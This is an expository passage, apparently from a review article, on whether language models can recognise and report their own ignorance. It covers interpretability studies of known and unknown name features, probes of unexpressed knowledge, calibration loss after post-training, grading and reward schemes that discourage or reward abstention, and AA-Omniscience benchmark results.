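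Some directions were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One "known" direction responded to Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, while its "unknown" counterpart responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same two directions distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of name. The unknown direction was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

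The researchers then asked the 2-billion-weight chat model 100 questions about unknown names. It normally refused some of them. When they added the unknown direction to its activations, it refused nearly all of them, and the same change made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known direction reduced refusals slightly. With that change, the model invented an answer about a made-up player called Wilson Brown instead of refusing.

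These additions were about twice as large as the model's normal activations, so they show what the directions can do but not how much they matter in ordinary use. More convincing evidence on that point came when the researchers altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown direction. Refusals fell sharply, so the model must have been relying on that direction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

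Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Attention heads are components that move information between words, and certain heads move facts about a name to the place where the model will state them. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the unknown direction made them attend less to known names too.

The autoencoders learned these directions from the base version of Gemma, which Google had not yet trained to refuse. The signal therefore came from ordinary pre-training, and post-training appears to have connected it to refusals. This is strong evidence that a network can learn broadly from text and still represent which names it knows.

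Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller version of this circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation that is easier to interpret, used it to map which features influenced which, and tested the map by changing features in the real model.

According to their map, refusal is the default. Any question in chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model toward beginning its reply with an apology. A name activates "unknown name" features, which also push toward refusal. If the name is familiar, as Michael Jordan's is, features specific to him activate "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups. A parallel pathway can then supply the answer "Basketball". The model doesn't recognize the name Michael Batkin, so both groups stay active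 and it replies that it can't find a record of him.

Changing the features produced both kinds of error. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed them during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

This account is incomplete, however. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be very large compared with normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

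### When the name is familiar and the fact is missing

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one.

Karpathy's name had activated some of the "known answer" features, which suppressed the refusal even though the model did not have the fact. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited those features, the model refused. Simple familiarity networks make the same mistake with new combinations of familiar parts, as with the famous actor's missing birthday.

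The "known answer" features were less active for Karpathy than for Jordan. The model thus carried a graded signal that it knew less about Karpathy, but the difference was too small to trigger a refusal. One example can't show how often a stricter threshold would catch such errors, or how many right answers it would block.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signals about the question as a whole. Among questions that a small Gemma chat model answered, one feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature activates when information is reported as missing, such as when a news story says the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". Some of the questions included unknown names, so part of this result may again reflect name recognition.

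### How far signals exceed reports

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much more factual knowledge a model's activations contain than its outputs show. They put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking for facts that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a singer's record label. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model, added the right answer if it was missing, and ranked the answers by several methods. A method's score was the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher.

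One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. There were two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking by the model's probability put the right answer higher in three pairs, and asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five. A probe did so in all eight. A random ranking would do that about once in 15 tries, so this case proves little by itself.

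But the probe also did better on average, for every model and every type of question. Its score was 40% higher than that of the best method based on outputs (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama). On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

The practical gain was much smaller, partly because the 1,000 samples often did not include the right answer. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%.

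Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, give a reason to be cautious about calling this hidden knowledge. Different tests disagree about which facts a model knows, so they studied only whether the first piece of the right answer can be read from the middle layers. In many failures it could, but another piece had more support at the final step. In most of the models, raising the right piece's support to its usual level in successful answers put it first in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, however, so information that a researcher can extract may not be enough for the model to produce the fact.

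Gekhman and colleagues measured unexpressed answers. To report ignorance, a model needs a signal that it has no good answer to express. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) looked for such a signal in five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, using two sets of questions. SelfAware mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, many of them philosophical. CREPE contains questions people asked on Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. The table gives the range of AUROC across models for separating sound questions from unsound ones.

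| Method | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the question, without any model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Classifier using the model's confidence in its answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Probe on activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | | 0.65–0.70 |

The near-perfect probe scores on SelfAware are mostly due to wording, since the words alone are enough to score 0.87. On CREPE, where wording helps much less, the probes still do better than anything Wagner got from the models' outputs. A slightly different probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for each type of question, scored 0.74 to 0.78, while asking the models directly whether a question's premise was sound scored at most 0.67.

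This gap affected the models' behavior. When Wagner instructed a model to check premises, it disputed both sound and false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Giving the instruction only when a probe had flagged the question tripled the share of challenges that were justified. The activations therefore contained information that would have improved the model's replies, but the instruction alone did not get the model to use it.

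However, a question that nobody can answer is different from one that this model can't answer. Wagner's probes for unanswerable questions put ordinary questions that the model got wrong in the same group as those it got right. They would therefore be of little use for a missing birthday. For ordinary right and wrong answers, his results were more mixed:

| Model | AUROC from confidence in the answer | AUROC from activations |
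|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Each model answered at most 150 answerable questions, so the margins of error are wide. Only the 14-billion-parameter model shows a large advantage for activations. A model's probabilities often contain much of the available information about its ordinary errors, but a user who sees only a fluent answer doesn't get that information.

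### Whose ignorance does a probe detect?

A probe can predict errors without detecting anything about the particular model, just as a hedge can be triggered by a rare name. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history. A probe that only recognizes history questions will predict many of this model's errors, but it will also predict that the model doesn't know about Abraham Lincoln, even if the model does know about him.

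*Looking Inward* (2024) proposes two tests to distinguish these explanations. One test checks whether the predictions remain accurate on very different questions, where the same shortcuts are unlikely to work. The other checks whether a model predicts its own knowledge better than a second model trained to predict the first model's knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues had run a version of the second test on two models with 12 billion weights each, trained on different text. They compared the models' P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

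| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 46% | 41% |
| Average P(IK) of model B | 41% | 48% |

Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the set of questions that it could answer. If P(IK) measured only difficulty, both models would have given higher scores to the same set. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the individual model, but the differences in scores are only five to seven percentage points.

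They also trained each model to predict the other's results. Model B predicted its own results with an AUROC of 0.87, and model A predicted B's with an AUROC of 0.85. The two models predicted A's results equally well. So another model of the same size can detect most of what P(IK) detects.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with probes. On standard tests, probes on a model's own activations predicted its success no better than probes on other models' activations. The researchers suggest this is because models largely get the same questions right, which leaves little specific to any one model for a probe to find. This is a good reason not to treat a high AUROC on a standard test as a measure of self-knowledge.

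The objection is weaker against the evidence on names. Fame predicts which names a model knows, but a model can learn how common a name is only from its own training text. Whether it recognizes a name is therefore information about that model, even if most other models would recognize the name too. The result for songs released after Gemma's training supports this, though unusual titles may have contributed to it.

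Probes may also fail on new subjects. Servedio (2025) objects that many studies of truth signals used artificial statements, which limits what they show about text that models write themselves. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that probes for missing information transfer well between sets of questions that lack the same kind of information. It is unclear whether questions that nobody can answer produce the same signal, because the apparent difference shrinks after the researchers control for wording. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a probe that works on one kind of gap will work on another.

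Despite these objections, the evidence refutes the claim that broad learning makes it impossible for a model to report what it does not know. A model can be set to decline whenever P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, is low, and P(IK) beat chance on code, stories and math after training on trivia alone. Gemma and Claude also decline in ordinary replies, and these refusals change when researchers alter the features for known and unknown names. This answers the objection that P(IK) is an added output and not the model's own report. These networks store what they know in shared weights, yet whether they recognize a name still affects whether they answer.

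The evidence gives less support to the idea that models can report what they don't know without giving up correct answers. Most AUROC values for ordinary errors are below 0.9, a range in which the simulation by Yona and colleagues showed large losses of correct answers. Name recognition also doesn't help with the many questions that ask for an obscure fact about a famous person, because a model can recognize the name without knowing the fact. Better probes might improve on these figures, which come mostly from models far smaller than today's strongest.

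## How does training change what models admit?

During pre-training, developers reward a network only for predicting text, and this favors accurate probabilities. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why with an example. Suppose that on some group of questions a base model gives 70% probability to its favorite answer, counting every way of wording it, but this answer is right only 60% of the time. The model's average log loss on whether the favorite is right is then

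−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696.

If the model gave its favorite answer 60% and raised the probabilities of the other answers in proportion, the loss would fall to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on its favorite answers exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They assume pre-training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn.

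This adjustment is easy only if the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each answer. It can plausibly do this for a question about the capital of France, but less plausibly for a long calculation, where the result depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted good calibration only for base models that answer directly.

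They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and measured the model's confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, including the smallest, were well calibrated on trivia, hard factual questions and math. Base models that reasoned before answering were poorly calibrated on math. On grade-school problems, for example, their most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it, so their confidence was too low.

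However, this confidence is an internal signal, and a user normally sees only one answer. Even a perfectly calibrated base model states a guessed birthday with as little hedging as one it has learned. Its training text contains few examples of admitting this kind of ignorance, because people who don't know a stranger's birthday rarely say so in writing.

### Calibration before and after post-training

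OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the base version of GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. This means the probabilities the model assigned to its answers generally matched how often those answers were correct. The report found that post-training reduced this calibration, even though it greatly improved GPT-4's score on a test of common misconceptions.

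Newer measurements show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. It measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so 0 is perfect. It also tested the post-trained models with and without the chat format, which marks text as coming from the user or the assistant. The table gives the average calibration error over the six models.

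| Measure of confidence | Base model | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether an answer is right | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Confidence stated as a percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but calibration worsened on every measure. Post-training itself caused most of the loss in calibration, and the chat format caused a little.

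The base models' stated percentages were already far less accurate than their probabilities. Part of this difference comes from the test, because a model's probabilities for the four answer letters must add up to 100%, while it can state 90% confidence in all four answers. Even so, a base model can have accurate probabilities and still report its confidence inaccurately.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer appears in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. They improved calibration without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's. But three-quarters of the answers in this test were wrong, so lowering confidence in every answer would also have improved calibration. The result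 shows that the wording of a request can shift a model's confidence, but it doesn't show that the shift helps the model separate right answers from wrong ones.

Some kinds of post-training harm calibration more than others. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example dialogues, and a version further trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Only the last was badly calibrated. They attribute the difference to log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities and is used in pre-training and in fine-tuning on examples, but not in preference training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also point to reward models, networks that developers often use in place of human raters, because they tend to give higher scores to confident replies whether or not those replies are right.

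Poor calibration alone would be a minor problem, since developers can rescale a model's confidence afterwards. Post-training would cause a more serious problem if it also changed which questions a model tries to answer.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

The people who write example dialogues draw on their own knowledge, so their answers may include facts that the model never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, factual questions and classed a fact as unknown if the model failed to give it in 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts.

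The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. With longer training, accuracy on test questions closely followed the formula

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned),

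in percentage points. Learning a new fact thus cost about as much accuracy as practicing a known one gained.

Training only on unknown facts made the model worse even at recalling facts it had known well. It answered 95.6% of questions about those well-known facts correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% if training continued until it had learned every example. A model trained equally long on facts it knew well scored 98.4%. Accuracy also fell on types of question missing from the fine-tuning set, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming company founders.

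Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Another possibility is that the new facts interfere with the old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that after a model learns new facts, the answers it learned become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Shared weights would explain this, because storing one fact also affects the recall of others. If so, distributed storage contributes directly to these errors, but by damaging the model's knowledge rather than by hiding gaps in it.

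The answers given for unknown facts in the training examples make a large difference. Gekhman and colleagues took a set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to questions about those facts with "I don't know". The table shows the results per 100 test questions.

| Label on unknown facts | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Short | 43 | 57 | 0 |
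| True answer | Long | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Short | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know" | Long | 34 | 21 | 44 |

With short training, the new labels removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones. Long training also did less harm with these labels, which fits both explanations, because an "I don't know" label neither rewards the network for making up an answer nor gives it a new fact to store.

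Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how the labels have this effect. During fine-tuning, a network can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. It then falls back on this blind guess when a new question is unfamiliar.

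They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C, while the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved toward 50% B and 50% C, whatever the right answer was.

Researchers trained three models on trivia questions with different labels. The model trained on true answers to every question gave more false answers as new questions became less familiar. The model trained with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that reply instead. The third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, and how often it abstained was unrelated to how familiar a question was.

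The third model shows why ordinary text is poor training for abstention, because the admissions of ignorance in it don't match the gaps in a model's knowledge either. The second model shows that a network can connect such admissions to its own gaps once the labels match them, which requires some signal of familiarity.

### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Developers also train models with rewards, and they judge the results by test scores. Right-or-wrong grading gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday averages 1/365 of a point, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading.

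They propose to penalize wrong answers according to a confidence threshold, t, which the instructions would state. A wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points, and an abstention would still score 0. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Their paper gives this penalty as 2, but the formula makes it 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points. At exactly 75%, it makes no difference.

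Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first model abstains and the second guesses, getting 4 right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the second model scores 64 points and the first scores 60. If graders deduct 3 points for each wrong answer, the second model's score falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the first model's stays at 60.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold because no single level of caution is best for every penalty. With a stated threshold, a model can follow one policy for all penalties, answering when its confidence is above the threshold and abstaining otherwise. They also want mainstream tests to include these penalties, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while most other tests still rewarded guessing.

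The argument explains why models fail to abstain better than it explains why they leave out caveats. If a test grades only the final answer, a model loses no points by adding that it is guessing, so the test neither discourages nor encourages it to express doubt. The argument also depends on how closely training follows test scores, but the connection is direct when developers use right-or-wrong grading as the reward.

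Kang and colleagues tested the effect of the reward by training two models that could either answer or abstain. For both, a right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 for the first model and 0 for the second. On a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more and the second abstained more.

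Kang and colleagues found a related problem in reward models. If the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training were all correct replies, the model learned to rate any unfamiliar reply as correct. A developer who used it to train an assistant would accidentally reward made-up claims. They reduced this problem by using reward models that give unfamiliar claims low scores.

### Rewards that make abstention worthwhile

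In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave two small post-trained models +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above 50%. The training method samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the method reinforces the abstentions. If it also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest, and in such groups the models abstained less often as training went on.

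For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same questions, scoring every response except a right answer as −1. They also tried fine-tuning, with "I don't know" as the label for every question that a model had not answered correctly in any of 256 attempts. The table shows average percentages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
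|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| "I don't know" labels | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Reward of 0 for abstaining | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Training with the new reward removed most of the original models' wrong answers and lowered coverage by 1.1 percentage points for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen. A comparison with models trained on the right-or-wrong reward is fairer, because only the reward differs. With the new reward, coverage was 5.7 points lower for Llama and 10.0 points lower for Qwen, a loss of about 16% and 35% of their right answers. Wrong answers were lower by 43 points for Llama and 58 for Qwen.

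The researchers trained on only one of the four sets, and the gain carried over to the others. On one unfamiliar set, Llama's wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while its right answers stayed at about 44%. On grade-school math, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and right answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%.

Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels transferred much worse. On the same math problems, the fine-tuned model abstained 91.3% of the time and got only 2.4% right. Hu and colleagues describe a dilemma in which teaching a model to say "I don't know" may make it withhold answers it knows, while training it only on right answers forces it to guess. These results suggest that the dilemma is much less severe when the model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

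Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. For the table below, Llama answered questions from the dataset it had trained on, with the help of retrieved documents. The second column follows from the rewards.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% confidence | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
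| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The first abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. Raising the threshold from 0 to 50% removed 20.1 points of wrong answers and 3.7 points of right ones. Raising it further to 75% removed only 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 of right ones. A sensible policy would do roughly the same, since answers with a confidence between 50% and 75% should be right more often than wrong. The model can adjust its caution to the reward, but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones still limits how well it does.

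### Rewards for accurate confidence

A developer can avoid withholding answers by having the model answer every question and state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² grows with p, the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, the model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

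The training questions came from HotpotQA, where the model must combine information from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model on these questions and on six other sets.

| Test and training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
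| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| New sets: base model | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| New sets: right-or-wrong reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| New sets: confidence reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got the same score it would have got by claiming 100% confidence every time. The confidence reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the new sets, it halved the error without lowering accuracy, though the remaining error of 0.21 is still large.

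Training on math gave similar results. The confidence reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with it and 72.9% without it. On five other datasets, the reward reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.25 but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Fine-tuning the model first on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty reduced the error on these datasets further, to 0.18, but accuracy dropped to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

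Asking a model to analyze its uncertainty reduced calibration error much less than changing its reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to do this analysis before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward reached 0.09 even without that analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) also combines a reward for right answers with the Brier score, to make models that reason at length better calibrated without substantially reducing their accuracy.

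Some methods called calibration training teach a model to match a given distribution rather than to judge its own knowledge. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights to draw random numbers from a distribution described in the prompt. On types of distribution absent from the training set, errors typically fell by a factor of two to four, though some models became worse at arithmetic. This training addresses the biased coin problem, where a model states one probability and generates flips with another. The results are not evidence that models report their ignorance better, because the prompt supplies the correct distribution and the task does not depend on factual knowledge.

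### Whether training creates the failure

Pre-training doesn't produce honest reports, so post-training can't be the original cause of the failure. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B was barely better than random at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.54).

But post-training with right-or-wrong rewards makes models abstain less. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, Llama and Qwen abstained on about 15% of the questions before this training and almost never afterwards. The researchers also had Llama answer each question several times and kept the majority reply. Before training, taking more samples led to more right answers, more abstentions and fewer wrong answers. After training for accuracy alone, Llama hardly ever abstained, however many samples they took.

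Some of the information remains in the model after such training. In the HotpotQA experiment, the stated confidence of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had an AUROC of 0.50, but the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 for the stated confidence of the model rewarded for accurate confidence. On math, the stated confidence of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards scored 0.47, while a probe on the same model's activations reached 0.65. On familiar kinds of question, the confidence reward therefore seems mainly to have taught the model to report a signal that ordinary training leaves unused. On new sets of questions, the confidence-rewarded model's reports were more accurate than either the word probabilities or the probe.

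This strongly supports the tendency reading, since researchers got much better reports by changing the reward while keeping the network and the questions the same. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the size of the effect may differ in the largest models. However, rewarding abstention reduced the number of right answers in both of the models that Wei and colleagues trained. Rewarding accurate confidence reduced it only slightly, but only because the model still answered every question and the user had to decide which answers to trust. With an AUROC of about 0.69, a user who wanted few errors would also have to reject many right answers, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues.

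## Do models that know more admit ignorance less often?

If broad knowledge stops a model from noticing its gaps, the models that know the most should also guess most often when they should abstain. Comparisons between finished models can partly test this prediction, unlike experiments that train one small network at a time. The most useful data come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

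### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or reworded the ambiguous ones. Each has a short, exact answer. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case, and the answer is Faulkner County.

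Models answer without tools or documents. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer, and states that it is better to admit not knowing than to answer incorrectly. Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is partly correct if it is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8.

Under the grading instructions, a hedged guess counts as not attempted. In their example, a model says it doesn't know who first proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two philosophers. The response counts as not attempted even though one of the two is right. A wrong answer on this test is therefore nearly always a hallucination in the strict sense.

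Jackson and colleagues report accuracy, which is the same as coverage, and two other measures:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that are not correct. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. As in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, a wrong answer loses a point, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50%. The prompt doesn't mention this penalty, so the confidence threshold for answering is left to each model. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to remove this ambiguity by stating a threshold.

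In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its methodology page, it dropped the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, corrected some of the rest, and added new ones. The company warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

### The most knowledgeable models in late 2026

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with about 1.7 billion weights, judging by its name, had the third lowest, at 8%.

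The number of wrong answers follows from the published figures. Fable 5.2 gets 79 questions in 100 right, and its net score is 67, so it must get about 12 wrong. That leaves about 9 that it skips or gets partly right. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. (Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

Carbon's 4% is for its medium setting, which limits how much it reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 58%, a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11% at the high setting. The table shows what these figures, and those for two other models, imply per 100 questions.

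| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Skipped or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

(Rounding accounts for the small mismatches. The accuracy of Opus 5.5 is the only value that fits its net score and its hallucination rate.)

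In the table, the hallucination rate rises with every step up in accuracy, which fits the claim. But the table covers only four models from two companies, with the two from Anthropic at the top, and the number of wrong answers doesn't follow the same order.

The Gemini results are also hard to reconcile with the impossibility reading. Argon can correctly answer about half of a set of questions written to be hard for experts outside the field, and when it chooses to answer, it is right about 96% of the time. A model that abstained at random would be about as accurate on the questions it answered as it would have been on the ones it skipped. Argon clearly has a usable signal of which questions it can answer correctly and acts on it, though it may also be withholding many right answers, and nobody outside Google can tell how many from these figures.

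The hallucination rate also doesn't seem to be fixed by what the weights contain. Carbon's rate rises from 4% to 11% when the setting changes from medium to high. Fable 5.2, by contrast, stays at 12 or 13 wrong answers in 100 between its high and max settings, while its accuracy rises from 77% to 79%.

### Why the hallucination rate can mislead

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5, but almost any user would prefer it because it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

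This happens because the hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all the questions a model fails to get right, and that total shrinks as the model learns. Suppose a model gets 50 questions in 100 right and 10 wrong, and skips 40. Its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to skip, it gets 80 right and the same 10 wrong, and its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%. It skips fewer questions only because it knows more of the answers.

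The effect is large enough to distort a ranking. The Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall score for models, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. If Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention in every 100 questions with a right answer, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.14 points because its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20. Its overall score would fall by about 0.04 points even though it answered more questions correctly.

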